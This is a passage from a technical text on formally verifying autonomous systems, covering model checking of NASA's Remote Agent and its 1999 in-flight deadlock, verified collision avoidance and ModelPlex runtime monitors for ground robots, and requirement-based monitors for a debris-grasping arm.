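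Azaiez and colleagues plan a longer version of their survey that will examine tools, engineering representations, application domains and multi-robot systems. Their list does not include the source of each specification. Readers cannot tell from the published counts how many of the 130 model-checking papers checked a property from a hazard analysis rather than one the researchers simply thought sensible.

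## Model checking the task executive of NASA's Remote Agent

NASA launched the probe Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test new technology, including Remote Agent, a program that worked out the spacecraft's actions from a few goals. In 1997, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center had model-checked part of the program and found five errors. In May 1999, less than a day after taking control of the probe, Remote Agent stopped carrying out its plan. The cause was an error of the same form as one of those five, in code that nobody had model-checked. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* (Havelund, Lowry and colleagues) describes both episodes.

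### What the executive decided

Operators normally send a spacecraft a detailed list of timed commands, but they gave Remote Agent goals instead. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) reports that the flight experiment had only two goals: to spend an hour a day working out the spacecraft's orbit, and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. A planner turned these goals into a schedule of tasks. A diagnosis program called Livingstone inferred from commands and sensor data which parts of the spacecraft were working, and suggested repairs.

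The executive carried out the plan and made many decisions itself. When the task was to take navigation images, it chose the individual camera commands and checked that the camera stayed on. If a device turned off when the plan required it to be on, the executive issued commands to turn it back on. When a task failed, it could try another method or request a repair from Livingstone. If nothing worked, it abandoned the plan, tried to put the spacecraft into a safe state and requested a new plan.

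The executive ran many tasks at once, which could conflict, for instance if one needed the camera on and another needed it off. A task therefore had to lock a condition such as "camera on" in a shared table before bringing it about. A separate database recorded which conditions held on the spacecraft. A background program, the daemon, compared the table with the database whenever either changed. If a condition that a task relied on had stopped holding, the daemon had to start a recovery or interrupt the task.

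### From LISP to a SPIN model

The Ames researchers studied this locking mechanism in April and May 1997 using SPIN, a model checker for programs whose parts run concurrently. SPIN can't read LISP, the language of the executive, so they rewrote the relevant code by hand in SPIN's modelling language, PROMELA. They kept the operations on the lock table and dropped most other details, which reduced about 3,000 lines to 500. They also limited the number of tasks and conditions in the model.

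SPIN accounts for every order in which the tasks can take their steps. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a test run follows one of them. Different orders often lead to the same state, so the checker doesn't have to replay them all. Each task can be at any of 11 points, before its first step or after any of the ten, which gives only 121 combinations of positions, ignoring the values of variables.

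Adding tasks soon removes this advantage, because of the same state-space explosion as in the corridor model. A set of n tasks with k states each can have up to kⁿ combined states, so ten tasks with five states each can have up to 9,765,625. SPIN reduces the number by skipping some orders of execution that cannot affect the result, but the researchers still had to abstract the model, removing detail until the search was manageable. Their models typically had between 3,000 and 200,000 states, and SPIN searched each in 20 seconds or less.

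Abstraction can hide an error by removing the detail that causes it. It can also introduce a false error if the simplified model can do something that the program can't. The researchers simplified the executive by judgement, without proving that the model would keep the program's errors. Every error they found in the model was also in the LISP code, but they acknowledged that they might have removed others. Building the model was also slow, taking about 12 person-weeks, while the verification took about one week.

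### Two properties and five errors

The researchers checked two properties. The release property required every task to release all its locks before it ended. They expressed it as an assertion, a condition that SPIN tests whenever a run reaches a given line. The abort property required that, if a condition stopped holding, the tasks relying on it would eventually stop, either by themselves or because the daemon interrupted them. In temporal logic it has the form

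G (broken → F informed)

Members of the programming team had suggested properties to check. Havelund and colleagues do not mention a hazard analysis, and both properties concern the executive's internal bookkeeping rather than a particular danger to the spacecraft.

One of the five errors violated the release property and three violated the abort property. The fifth made some code run twice instead of once, which wasted a little time. The first four were concurrency errors, which appear only when tasks interleave in an unexpected order. For example, the programmers had made tasks release their locks if the daemon interrupted them, but had not protected the releasing code itself, so an interruption there ended the task with a lock still in place.

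One violation of the abort property involved the daemon. After each check, it compared event counters to see whether anything had changed while it was working. If nothing had, it waited for the next event. SPIN found a run in which a condition broke after the daemon had compared the counters but before it began to wait, so the daemon missed the broken condition. The researchers recommended putting the comparison and the wait inside a critical section, a stretch of code that the scheduler may not interrupt.

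The programming team told them that testing would probably not have revealed these errors, and that the work had exposed a major design flaw.

### The deadlock in flight

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of 17 May 1999. At about 7 a.m. the next day, it failed to command the ion engine to stop. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (1999) that the spacecraft was healthy and in no apparent danger. But someone had to intervene, because the project had limited thrusting to about 12 hours to keep the spacecraft on course for an asteroid encounter in July.

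Two of the executive's tasks were each waiting for the other. Call them A and B. Task A waits for event 1 and then signals event 2, while task B waits for event 2 and then signals event 1. To avoid missing an event that arrives while it is busy, A keeps a record of how many times event 1 has occurred, and waits only if the count has not changed. The deadlock arises as follows:

1. A signals event 2, and B starts working.
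2. A compares its recorded count for event 1 with the current count. They match, so A is about to wait.
3. Before A begins to wait, the scheduler switches to B, which signals event 1. The count goes up, but no task is waiting for the event yet, so the signal has no other effect.
4. B waits for the next event 2.
5. A resumes where it left off and waits for event 1, without looking at the count again.
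6. A cannot continue until B signals event 1, and B cannot continue until A signals event 2.

With a critical section around steps 2 and 5, B could signal only before A's comparison or after A had begun to wait. In the first case, A's comparison would detect the changed count, and in the second, the signal would restart A. The daemon's error in 1997 was also a comparison followed by an unprotected wait. That error left a broken condition unnoticed, while the one in flight stopped the plan.

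Nayak and colleagues report that the deadlock required such unlikely timing that it had never occurred in thousands of opportunities on the ground. Realistic tests were also scarce. One of the most realistic test rigs, which used spare flight hardware, could run only ten tests in four weeks.

### Diagnosis by the flight team and by model checking

The flight team used the executive's low-level commands, which still worked, to collect information from the spacecraft, and then stopped the experiment. By late Tuesday afternoon they had identified the cause, the missing critical section, without using a model checker.

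On Friday the Ames researchers received the source code and set out to find the error over a weekend, without help from the flight team. They knew only that it involved communication between a planner process and an executive process. One group read the code and extracted about 700 suspicious lines. A second group, which did not know where the first group suspected the error, built a simplified version in Java and checked it with Java PathFinder, a tool the researchers had written after the 1997 study to translate Java programs into PROMELA for SPIN. By Sunday, Java PathFinder had reported the deadlock that occurred in flight.

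The diagnosis was quick, but the 1997 study is stronger evidence that model checking can find unknown errors. This time the researchers knew that the software had failed, reading the code had narrowed the search, and people in both groups recognised the pattern from 1997. The model checker only confirmed that the suspicious code could deadlock.

The Java version also needed an abstraction, because an event counter that can grow without limit gives the model infinitely many states. The researchers made the counter run 0, 1, 2 and then return to 0. If exactly three events arrive between two comparisons, this counter appears unchanged, so the model waits where the real program would continue. They later built a tool that removes the counters and keeps only facts such as "the task's count equals the event's count". When the tool can't determine whether a fact is still true after a step, the model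 checker tries both possibilities. The resulting model includes everything the program can do, but it may also include behavior the program can't produce, which can cause false alarms.

### Why nobody had checked the faulty code

Havelund and colleagues give two reasons why the 1997 study did not catch the faulty code. The study was meant to evaluate the technique rather than to validate Remote Agent, and its researchers were not asked to model the whole executive and lacked the resources to do so. The programmers also wrote the faulty code after the study had ended. Model checking had already found an error of this kind, but the result applied only to the code in the model. An enforced rule that programmers put every comparison followed by a wait in a critical section would have applied the lesson to new code.

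Ron Garret, who designed the special language that the executive's programmers used, later gave another explanation in Bell's interview *LISP in Space*. Garret says the language's structure was supposed to make deadlocks impossible, and that a formal proof supported this, provided that programmers used only the language's own constructs. A colleague who could not see how to do something within the language called a lower-level LISP function instead. Garret blames himself for not explaining the restriction.

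His account fits the missing critical section, but he says his memory of the details is fuzzy. He says the team restarted the stuck program and let it continue, whereas the team's 1999 paper says they stopped the experiment. The word "proof" seems too strong for the 1997 study, which searched a simplified model and found errors in it. Still, if programmers had to avoid certain functions for a guarantee to hold, someone needed to tell them and check that they complied.

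The team wrote a correction for the error, but the project's managers decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough. They judged the deadlock very unlikely to recur in a new six-hour run, and the team prepared a procedure in case it did. The run took place that Friday. A lost message, which a model of the lock table would not have covered, left Remote Agent with the wrong information about the state of the ion engine, but the run still met the remaining 30 per cent of the experiment's objectives.

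A single command, sent from the ground or by the spacecraft's own fault protection, could disable Remote Agent completely. This further safeguard did not depend on the executive being correct.

### Behaviour trees in 2025 and 2026

Many robots now use behaviour trees, such as the one in Nav2, for the work that the executive did on Deep Space 1. On each pass through the tree, called a tick, every branch that runs reports that it has succeeded, has failed or is still running. A sequence runs its branches in order until one fails, while a selector runs them in order until one succeeds.

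Researchers have automated much of the translation that took so long in 1997. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (Ingrand, 2025) presents a way to convert behaviour trees automatically into Fiacre, a formal language. Engineers can model-check the result and then run the same model on the robot in place of the usual behaviour-tree software. They don't have to write a separate model by hand that might differ from the program, though the functions that carry out the robot's actions are still ordinary C or C++ code.

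Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *BehaVerify*, address state explosion by treating a whole tick as one step. A model that records each node visit must track the current node and the status of every leaf. For a benchmark tree of 263 nodes, that gives about 2²²⁶ possible states, although only about 74,000 are reachable. With one step per tick, there are about 1,000 possible states. Checking the largest tree, which had 2,055 nodes, took 2.24 seconds for a property in a branching-time logic and 153.65 seconds for one in LTL. A tree with many nodes can therefore still be checked, but this tree had very little data, with only about 8,200 possible states.

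The tool also found a flaw in a version of Ingrand's drone controller, recreated as closely as the tool allowed. The drone was supposed to land whenever its battery became critical. But if it was already responding to a low battery, the tree resumed that response without checking the battery again, and the drone failed to land. Ingrand's earlier check had missed the flaw because its specification did not cover the battery.

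Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues (2025), in *AS2FM*, found a similar mistake in an assembly robot that checked whether it had dropped a block only before starting to move it. They modelled the robot's ROS 2 software and behaviour tree as 14 communicating state machines. They then used statistical model checking, which estimates how often a property holds by simulating random runs. The estimate was 0.499 for the original tree and 1 after they made it keep checking. But they allowed an error of up to 0.01, so one run in a hundred could still fail. Such a check could easily miss a deadlock as rare as Remote Agent's.

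BehaVerify searches exhaustively, but it assumes that the robot's surroundings change only between ticks. If an engineer modelled Remote Agent's daemon with the counter comparison and the wait in the same tick, no event could arrive between them, and the model checker would miss the error that SPIN found in 1997.

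## A ground robot proved not to collide, and a monitor for the proof's assumptions

The corridor model jumps from one state to the next, but a real robot keeps moving between decisions. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) models this motion and proves that a broad class of controllers for wheeled robots avoids collisions. The proofs use KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with physical movement. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, who both worked on the paper, also developed ModelPlex, a method for checking, while a robot is running, whether the assumptions of such a proof still hold.

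### Decisions and motion in one program

Mitsch and colleagues started from the dynamic window algorithm, a well-known way of steering around obstacles. At each decision, the algorithm considers the pairs of forward speed and turning rate that the robot can reach within a short time. It discards any pair from which the robot could not stop before hitting something, then picks the remaining pair that makes the most progress. The proof concerns the discarding step, because if every remaining pair is safe, it doesn't matter which one the robot picks.

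They describe the robot and its surroundings as a hybrid program, which mixes ordinary program steps with differential equations:

- x := θ gives x the value θ, and x := * gives it an arbitrary value.
- ?F lets the run continue only if F is true.
- α; β runs α and then β, α ∪ β runs one or the other, and α* repeats α any number of times, including zero.
- {x′ = θ & F} lets x change at the rate θ for any length of time, as long as F stays true.

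A one-dimensional version for the gauge robot can be written in two lines. Let d be the distance to a stationary obstacle, v the speed and a the acceleration.

decide: a := −b ∪ (?v = 0; a := 0) ∪ (?safe; a := A)

move: t := 0; {d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε}

The robot may always brake at rate b, may stay still once it has stopped, and may accelerate at rate A if the condition "safe" holds. It then moves until its next decision, which comes within ε seconds. The model requires v ≥ 0 because braking does not send a robot backwards.

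Differential dynamic logic is a language for stating and proving properties of such programs. The formula [α]φ means that φ is true after every possible run of α, and ⟨α⟩φ means that it is true after at least one. For the gauge robot, the property to prove is

d > v²/(2b) → [(decide; move)*] d > 0

In words, a robot that starts with enough room to brake never touches the obstacle. The motion may end after any time up to ε, so "every run" includes every moment between decisions. A, b and ε can take any values that make physical sense, so one proof covers a family of robots.

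### Deriving the safe distance

The remaining task is to work out what "safe" has to say. In the worst case, the robot accelerates for a full cycle of ε seconds before it can decide to brake. During that cycle it travels εv + Aε²/2 and reaches a speed of v + Aε, from which it needs a further (v + Aε)²/(2b) to stop. Expanding the square and collecting terms gives the condition that Mitsch and colleagues use:

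d > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

Suppose the robot travels at 1 metre per second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared, accelerates at 1 and decides every 0.1 seconds. It covers 10.5 centimetres in one cycle while speeding up to 1.1 metres per second, then needs 30.25 centimetres to stop. The formula gives the same total, 0.25 + 1.5 × 0.105 = 0.4075 metres. For an identical robot that decides every 0.05 seconds, Mitsch and colleagues list 0.33 metres, which also agrees with the formula. The distance depends strongly on speed, and a fixed threshold of 5 centimetres would be enough for the first robot only up to about 0.2 metres per second.

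The proof works by induction, like the earlier one about any number of people in the corridor. The property to preserve is d > v²/(2b), which means the robot still has room to brake. While the robot brakes, its distance to the obstacle and the distance it needs to stop shrink at the same rate, so the margin stays constant. While it stands still, neither distance changes. It may accelerate only if it will still have room to brake at the end of the cycle. Every choice therefore preserves the property, so it continues to hold however many decisions the robot makes.

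In two dimensions, the robot drives along curves. To avoid solving the equations for these curves exactly, Mitsch and colleagues prove that the robot cannot leave a certain square around its last position. This makes the robot somewhat more cautious than necessary. An obstacle 57 centimetres away on the diagonal can stop the example robot from accelerating, although 41 centimetres would be enough. The model also treats the robot as a point, so an engineer must enlarge the obstacles to account for its body. The proof also requires that the robot is not touching an obstacle at the start, but the paper's starting condition omits this.

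### Who is to blame for a collision

A robot cannot avoid every collision, because someone can run into it while it is parked. Mitsch and colleagues therefore prove several guarantees that divide responsibility for avoiding collisions differently. The distances below are for the example robot, with obstacles that move at up to 1.5 metres per second. For passive friendly safety, the obstacle is someone pushing a trolley who takes 0.5 seconds to react and then slows at 1.5 metres per second squared.

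| Guarantee | What the robot ensures | What the proof assumes about obstacles | Distance needed to accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static safety | It never touches an obstacle | They never move | 0.41 m |
| Passive safety | It touches nothing while it is moving | They keep below a known top speed | 1.38 m |
| Passive friendly safety | It also leaves them room to stop | Their reaction time and braking are known too | 2.88 m |
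| Passive orientation safety | While moving, it avoids what it can see and can stop within the area it has observed | Those outside its view keep clear of it | 1.38 m from visible obstacles |

Passive safety means the robot is not moving at impact. It needs more space than static safety because the obstacle may approach while the robot stops, which takes 0.65 seconds here. But a passively safe robot can still stop right in front of a trolley that has no room to brake. Passive friendly safety rules this out. Its theorem uses both operators of the logic because every run of the robot must leave the obstacle at least one way to stop without a collision. Under this definition, a collision is the fault of the person with the trolley if they don't brake, but a safety engineer would still count the injury.

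Moving obstacles also make the robot much slower. Mitsch and colleagues calculate that a robot that brakes and accelerates at 1 metre per second squared can pass through a doorway with 25 centimetres of clearance at up to 0.61 metres per second if nothing else moves. If obstacles can approach at 1 metre per second, the limit falls to 0.12 metres per second. Further theorems permit somewhat less cautious driving, for instance by using the distance from the obstacle to the robot's planned curve. Others cover obstacles that can change direction at any time between the robot's decisions, or any number of obstacles with different top speeds.

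### Imperfect sensors and progress towards the goal

Mitsch and colleagues also prove passive safety for robots that don't know their exact position or speed. If the position can be wrong by 5 centimetres, the robot adds 5 centimetres to the distance it must keep from obstacles. If its speed reading can be 0.1 metres per second too low, it calculates as if it were travelling that much faster, which raises the required distance from a stationary obstacle from 41 centimetres to about 48. The proof does not cover errors in measuring the distance to the obstacle, which they left for future work.

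These errors need firm upper limits. An engineer with only a statistical estimate can use a limit that the error rarely exceeds, but the result is then only a probability of safety. Someone has to measure that probability and decide whether it is acceptable.

A robot that never moves satisfies every guarantee in the table, so the work also includes theorems about progress. In the simplest, the robot drives along a straight line without obstacles and has to stop inside a goal region. If the region is long enough for the robot's approach speed, at least one run reaches it and no run overshoots it. At 0.5 metres per second, the example robot needs a region just over 11 centimetres long. Another theorem shows that the robot can cross an intersection if the other vehicle never drops below a minimum speed. Without that assumption, the other vehicle could stop in the intersection and never leave.

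A proof that at least one run reaches the goal is a weak guarantee, because a poor controller might never choose that run. For straight-line motion, Mitsch and colleagues also verified a stricter controller that always reaches the goal before a deadline. They did not prove that a robot steering freely among moving obstacles reaches any goal.

KeYmaera carried out 85 per cent of the proof steps automatically. The researchers supplied the properties that stay true throughout a run, such as d > v²/(2b), and simplified some of the arithmetic. The percentage is a poor measure of the human effort, because finding the right property counts as one step but may take longer than hundreds of automatic ones.

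### A verified fallback for an unverified controller

The theorems apply to any controller that makes only the choices the model allows. But developers often change their controllers, which may include learned components that are very hard to verify. The Simplex architecture, which goes back to work by Seto and colleagues (1998) and Sha (2001), lets developers use such controllers without verifying them. The unverified controller proposes an action, a decision module checks it, and a simpler, verified controller takes over if the action fails the check. *GURU* (2026), which applies the pattern to teams of learned agents, lists earlier uses in aircraft flight control and spacecraft.

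The fallback does not have to do the same job as the main controller, which *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental to Simplex. The gauge robot's fallback could simply brake, but the decision module must switch to it while braking can still prevent a collision. At 1 metre per second the robot needs 25 centimetres to stop, so switching at 20 centimetres is too late. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the switching rule can be only as good as the designer's knowledge of the states from which the fallback can recover. For the gauge robot, that knowledge comes from the proof, which shows that braking prevents a collision whenever d > v²/(2b), assuming the brakes work as modelled.

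### How ModelPlex derives a monitor

Simplex requires a switching rule but does not specify how to obtain one. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives the rule from the verified model with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. Besides checking the controller, a full ModelPlex monitor checks for any sign that the robot or its surroundings have departed from the model, whereas a monitor generated from a temporal-logic requirement checks only for violations of that requirement.

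It might seem enough to monitor the safety property itself. For the gauge robot this would mean checking that d > 0, and the alarm would sound on contact. ModelPlex derives an earlier check in four steps:

1. Take a model that the prover has already shown to be safe, here (decide; move)*.
2. Give each variable two values, one from the previous sample and one from the current sample, such as v and v⁺.
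3. Write a formula stating that at least one run of (decide; move) leads from the old values to the new ones. This uses the ⟨ ⟩ operator.
4. Let the prover simplify the formula until no program steps or differential equations remain. It cannot finish the proof, because the sensor readings don't exist yet. The arithmetic conditions left over become the monitor.

For the one-dimensional gauge robot, the result is

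(a⁺ = −b ∨ (v = 0 ∧ a⁺ = 0) ∨ (safe ∧ a⁺ = A)) ∧ 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε ∧ v ≥ 0 ∧ v⁺ ≥ 0 ∧ v⁺ = v + a⁺t⁺ ∧ d⁺ = d − vt⁺ − a⁺(t⁺)²/2

The part in the first brackets checks the decision. The rest checks that the next decision came in time and that the robot moved as predicted. For example, if the robot brakes from 1 metre per second for 0.1 seconds, its speed should fall to 0.8 and the distance should shrink by 9 centimetres. Sensor readings never match such equations exactly, so Mitsch and Platzer show how to include limited sensor error, clock drift and disturbance in the model before deriving the monitor.

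Mitsch and Platzer divide the work among three monitors. The controller monitor checks each command before it goes to the motors and replaces a forbidden one with a safe default. The model monitor compares the last two samples at the start of each cycle and triggers the fallback if the change between them does not fit the model. The prediction monitor checks whether the robot would stay safe until the next cycle if its motion differed from the model by up to a stated amount. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the run starts correctly and every pair of consecutive samples passes the model monitor, every sampled state is safe.

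They tested this in a simulation of a water tank that must not overflow, with a controller that ran every two seconds. At 4 seconds the controller chose an unsafe inflow, and the controller monitor replaced it at once. At 12 seconds extra water began to flow in, and the model monitor detected it at 14 seconds. The fallback kept the tank from overflowing because the disturbance was small.

For the ground robot, Mitsch and Platzer generated only a controller monitor, a formula with 108 operators, because KeYmaera X could not yet handle the equations for curved motion as a model monitor requires. The version that Mitsch and colleagues describe checks the robot's decisions and whether the obstacle's measured speed stays within the assumed maximum. It doesn't check whether the robot slows down as fast as the model predicts.

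### Weak brakes, a hidden person and a late alarm

Suppose the example robot is on a wet floor, where it brakes at 1 metre per second squared instead of 2. Slightly more than 41 centimetres from the obstacle, it accelerates for one cycle, as the rule permits, and then brakes. It hits the obstacle at almost 0.8 metres per second. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared. A controller monitor would raise no alarm, because every decision followed the rule. A model monitor would detect the difference after 0.1 seconds of braking, when the speed should be 0.9 metres per second but is still 1.0. That would not prevent the collision, because the monitor responds by braking and the robot is already braking.

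One of the theorems covers this danger if somebody foresees it. It assumes the motors and brakes may deliver only a fraction of what the controller commands. With a fraction of one half, the example robot must have 71 centimetres of clearance before it accelerates. The fraction has to come from brake tests on the worst floor the robot will drive on.

A different failure occurs when the scanner misses a person. The proof of passive orientation safety assumes that the robot detects everything within a certain angle, which is false if a pillar in the corridor blocks its view. Suppose someone steps out 30 centimetres ahead of a robot moving at a steady 1 metre per second. The robot can take up to a tenth of a second to start braking, and with that delay it hits the person at about 0.45 metres per second, even if the person stands still. The monitor gives no earlier warning because it relies on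 the same scanner.

An alarm can also come too late because the computer is slow. The proof requires a decision every 0.1 seconds. If the program freezes just after choosing to accelerate 41 centimetres from an obstacle, the robot reaches the obstacle in 0.35 seconds, still speeding up. A monitor on the same computer may freeze too, and the half-second timeout in ros2_control's wheel controller would come too late.

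Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that the model monitor may detect a deviation only after the system has become unsafe. Their prediction monitor is meant to address this, but it requires a limit on how far actual behavior can deviate from the model, and they say that no controller can guarantee safety without one. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) sets out what a safety case for a Simplex arrangement must examine, including whether the parts share sensors, power, processors or memory, and whether the decision module detects hazards early enough. The theorem about the robot does not establish any of these things.

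### From model to machine code, and work up to 2026

A programmer can introduce errors when turning a correct monitor formula into code. In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, including Mitsch and Platzer (2019), used a tool called VeriPhy to extend the proof to the monitor's machine code. They also changed the property from collision avoidance to waypoint following. They proved that their robot stays within a set tolerance of a path, obeys speed limits and can always drive on to the next waypoint. They argue that collision avoidance is hard to specify without restrictive assumptions about obstacles, so they leave the choice of waypoints to a planner and assume that it chooses safe ones.

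The team tested the monitor in a driving simulator and found that the assumptions held in practice, although more aggressive controllers broke them more often. The fallback is to brake as hard as possible, and each hard stop could make the gauge robot's loose battery slide off again. The formal guarantees assume perfect sensing. Engineers can widen the tolerance to allow for limited sensor error, but faulty sensors or an unsafe plan can still void some of the guarantees. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors do not measure the exact state.

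Recent research applies these methods to more complex controllers. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) uses differential dynamic logic and ModelPlex for a car steered by a neural network. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) combines a KeYmaera X proof with monitoring for part of Autoware, open-source software for driverless cars. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) derives shields, programs that block or replace unsafe actions, from proofs that leave some quantities adjustable.

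Automation has also improved. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) describes a program that writes proofs about continuous motion for KeYmaera X to check. KeYmaera X's trusted core stays the same, so a mistake in the new program cannot make the prover accept a false theorem.

None of these advances helps if the robot fails to see an obstacle. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) addresses that problem by applying the Simplex idea to perception, with a learned component and a simpler safety component exchanging information. It uses different algorithms or kinds of sensor because identical copies of a learned component tend to make the same mistakes, just as a second scanner beside the first would have missed the person behind the pillar.

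## A debris-grasping arm with runtime monitors built from requirements

ModelPlex derives its monitors from a model of the robot's motion that has already been proved safe. When no such model exists, engineers can build monitors from the robot's requirements. *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues, 2022) describes monitors built this way for a robotic arm designed to capture spent rocket stages in orbit.

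Rocket stages and other launch products make up about 18 per cent of catalogued space debris. To remove a stage, a service vehicle approaches it, closes a two-fingered gripper on its motor nozzle and pulls it closer. A software failure could end the mission, because nobody can easily reach the vehicle to repair it.

The vehicle's camera produces a point cloud, a set of 3D points on the target's surface. One program removes the background, thins out the points and discards isolated ones. A second program, the decision-making component, divides the nozzle into smooth patches, works out how the gripper could hold each one and selects the best grasp. A controller then moves the arm.

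### Twenty requirements for a nearly finished system

The system was almost complete when the team set out to verify it, and nobody had formalised detailed requirements for it. The team modelled its architecture and then wrote 20 requirements. Two apply to the whole system: the vehicle must grasp the target at the best grasp pose and draw it closer, and it must not collide with the target. The other 18 fill in the details, mostly for particular components. The team derived the requirements from the system's purpose and architecture, rather than from a hazard analysis as with the hot-spot rover.

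| Requirement | How the team checked it |
|---|---|
| The camera is at least 0.5 m from the target | They placed it at that distance |
| The target is motionless before contact | They gave it no initial motion |
| The arm follows a trajectory to the grasp pose | They watched the arm |
| The chosen grasp is the best by the stated criteria | Proof about a model of the program |
| The filtered point cloud is not empty | Proof and monitor |
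| The arm captures the target at the best grasp pose | Monitor |
| The total pulling distance is 0.3 to 0.5 m | Monitor |
| The gripper applies 180 newtons after contact | Monitor |

For the proofs, the team rewrote the two image and grasping programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They proved, for example, that the selected grasp is one of the candidates and has the best angle score. But Dafny lacks some library functions that the original Python programs use, so the team wrote simplified substitutes. If the substitute for the background filter would remove every point, it returns the whole unfiltered cloud instead, so its result is never empty. The proof does not show that the Python library does the same.

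Proving even one of these steps in full is difficult. The 2022 VerifyThis verification contest included the thinning-out step as a challenge. According to *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, the best three teams scored two out of five, and none proved that the output was a correct thinned version of the input.

### From an English sentence to a formula

The team wrote the requirements in FRETISH, a restricted form of English used by the requirements tool FRET. A FRETISH sentence has up to five fields: the operating mode in which the requirement applies, the condition that triggers it, the component responsible, the timing and the required response. Only the component and the response are mandatory, and the word "shall" joins them.

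The requirement about capturing the target at the right place went through four forms:

1. In English, it reads "The SVA shall capture the TGT at the BGP", where the abbreviations stand for the service vehicle's arm, the target and the best grasp pose.
2. In FRETISH, it becomes "SVA shall satisfy captured(TGT) ⇒ contactpoint(SVA, TGT) = BGP". The fields for mode, condition and timing are empty.
3. In temporal logic, it becomes ■(grasp ⇒ near). The operator ■ means "at every moment so far", which suits a monitor because a monitor has only the past to work with.
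4. The monitor itself is an automaton, a small machine that changes state with each event.

Translating the requirement into a monitor changed its meaning. "Equal to the best grasp pose" became "near" it, which allows for measurement error. The timing also changed. FRET interprets a missing timing field as "eventually", so the FRETISH sentence only requires the implication to hold at some moment, and it already holds before the arm moves because the arm has not captured anything yet. The monitor requires the implication to hold at every moment, which is surely what the English sentence means.

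In *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, 17 of the 20 requirements either have no timing word or use "eventually". The team built the monitors by hand, so they could supply the intended meaning. An automatic translation of the capture requirement as written would have produced a monitor that reports success at the first event and can never report a failure.

Some of the collision requirements are also weaker than they look. One requires that the vehicle's position never equal the target's. If "position" means the centre of each body, two bodies a metre wide collide while their centres are still a metre apart, and the formula remains true. In the experiments, the team used a more useful check, tracking the distance from each of the arm's joints to the grasping point. Another requirement forbids any part of the vehicle except the gripper from touching the target, but its FRETISH version applies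 only until the gripper has grasped the target. If the arm's elbow struck the nozzle during the pull, only the general rule against collisions would cover it.

### What a monitor can conclude from an unfinished run

To a monitor, a run is a series of events, such as "the gripper closed". The events so far form a finite trace, whereas a formula in temporal logic usually describes a run that goes on for ever. The monitor therefore has to consider every way in which the trace could continue. It returns one of three verdicts:

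- "true" if every continuation satisfies the property;
- "false" if every continuation violates it;
- "not yet known" if some continuations satisfy it and others violate it.

Farrell and colleagues split the last verdict into "currently true" and "currently false", depending on whether the trace so far satisfies the property. They also use a special event to mark the end of the run, at which point a provisional verdict becomes final.

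The form of the property determines which verdicts a monitor can reach while the robot is still running. A single collision makes G ¬collision false, but no finite trace can make it true, because a collision could still happen. Conversely, a capture makes F captured true, but the monitor can never find it false, because a capture could still happen later.

A monitor can never reach a final verdict on some properties during a run. For example, G (grasp → F release) requires the robot to eventually release whatever it grasps. After any finite trace, the robot could still satisfy this property by releasing what it is holding and doing the same after every later grasp, or violate it by grasping something and never letting go. The monitor would therefore always return "not yet known". If the property instead required release within 60 seconds, the monitor could report a violation when that time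 ran out without a release.

The monitor for the capture requirement has four states. It starts in "currently true" and moves to "currently false" when the gripper grasps something. If the next event shows that the gripper is near the best grasp pose, the monitor returns to "currently true". Otherwise it moves to "false" and stays there. The fourth state, "true", is for runs that end without a violation.

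Suppose the gripper closes on the nozzle, slips off and closes again in the wrong place:

| Event | Situation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. not grasp | The open gripper approaches | Currently true |
| 2. grasp | The fingers close | Currently false |
| 3. near | The gripper is at the best grasp pose | Currently true |
| 4. grasp | The fingers close again after slipping | Currently false |
| 5. not near | The gripper is away from the best grasp pose | False |

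If the fifth event had been "near" and the run had then ended, the final verdict would have been "true". The monitor uses only its current state and the next event, so it avoids the state-space explosion that limits model checking. However, it returns "false" only after the fingers have closed.

### Placing a monitor between two ROS programs

The team ran these automata with ROSMonitoring, a framework that Ferrando, Cardoso and colleagues designed to work with different versions of ROS and different specification languages. In the basic example from their paper *ROSMonitoring*, a "talker" program publishes messages on a channel named "chatter", and a "listener" program subscribes to it.

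The user names the channel in a configuration file. ROSMonitoring then changes the launch file so that the talker publishes on a new channel, "chatter_mon". The two programs can no longer communicate directly, so a monitor subscribes to "chatter_mon" and republishes the messages on "chatter". The monitor can first send each message to an oracle, a separate program that checks the property and returns a verdict. Engineers can therefore change the specification language without changing the robot's own programs.

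In logging mode, the monitor records every message and lets it through. It can also publish a warning when it finds a violation, but another program or a person must act on it. In filtering mode, the monitor republishes a message only if the oracle accepts it. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity, with speed limits of 10 for turning and 15 for driving straight. They chose these limits through testing to keep the rover from rolling over, and the monitor blocked any command that exceeded them.

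Blocking a command does not necessarily stop the robot. If a filter blocked a new velocity command for the gauge robot, the wheel controller would keep following the previous one until its half-second timeout.

### One injected fault and two failed requirements

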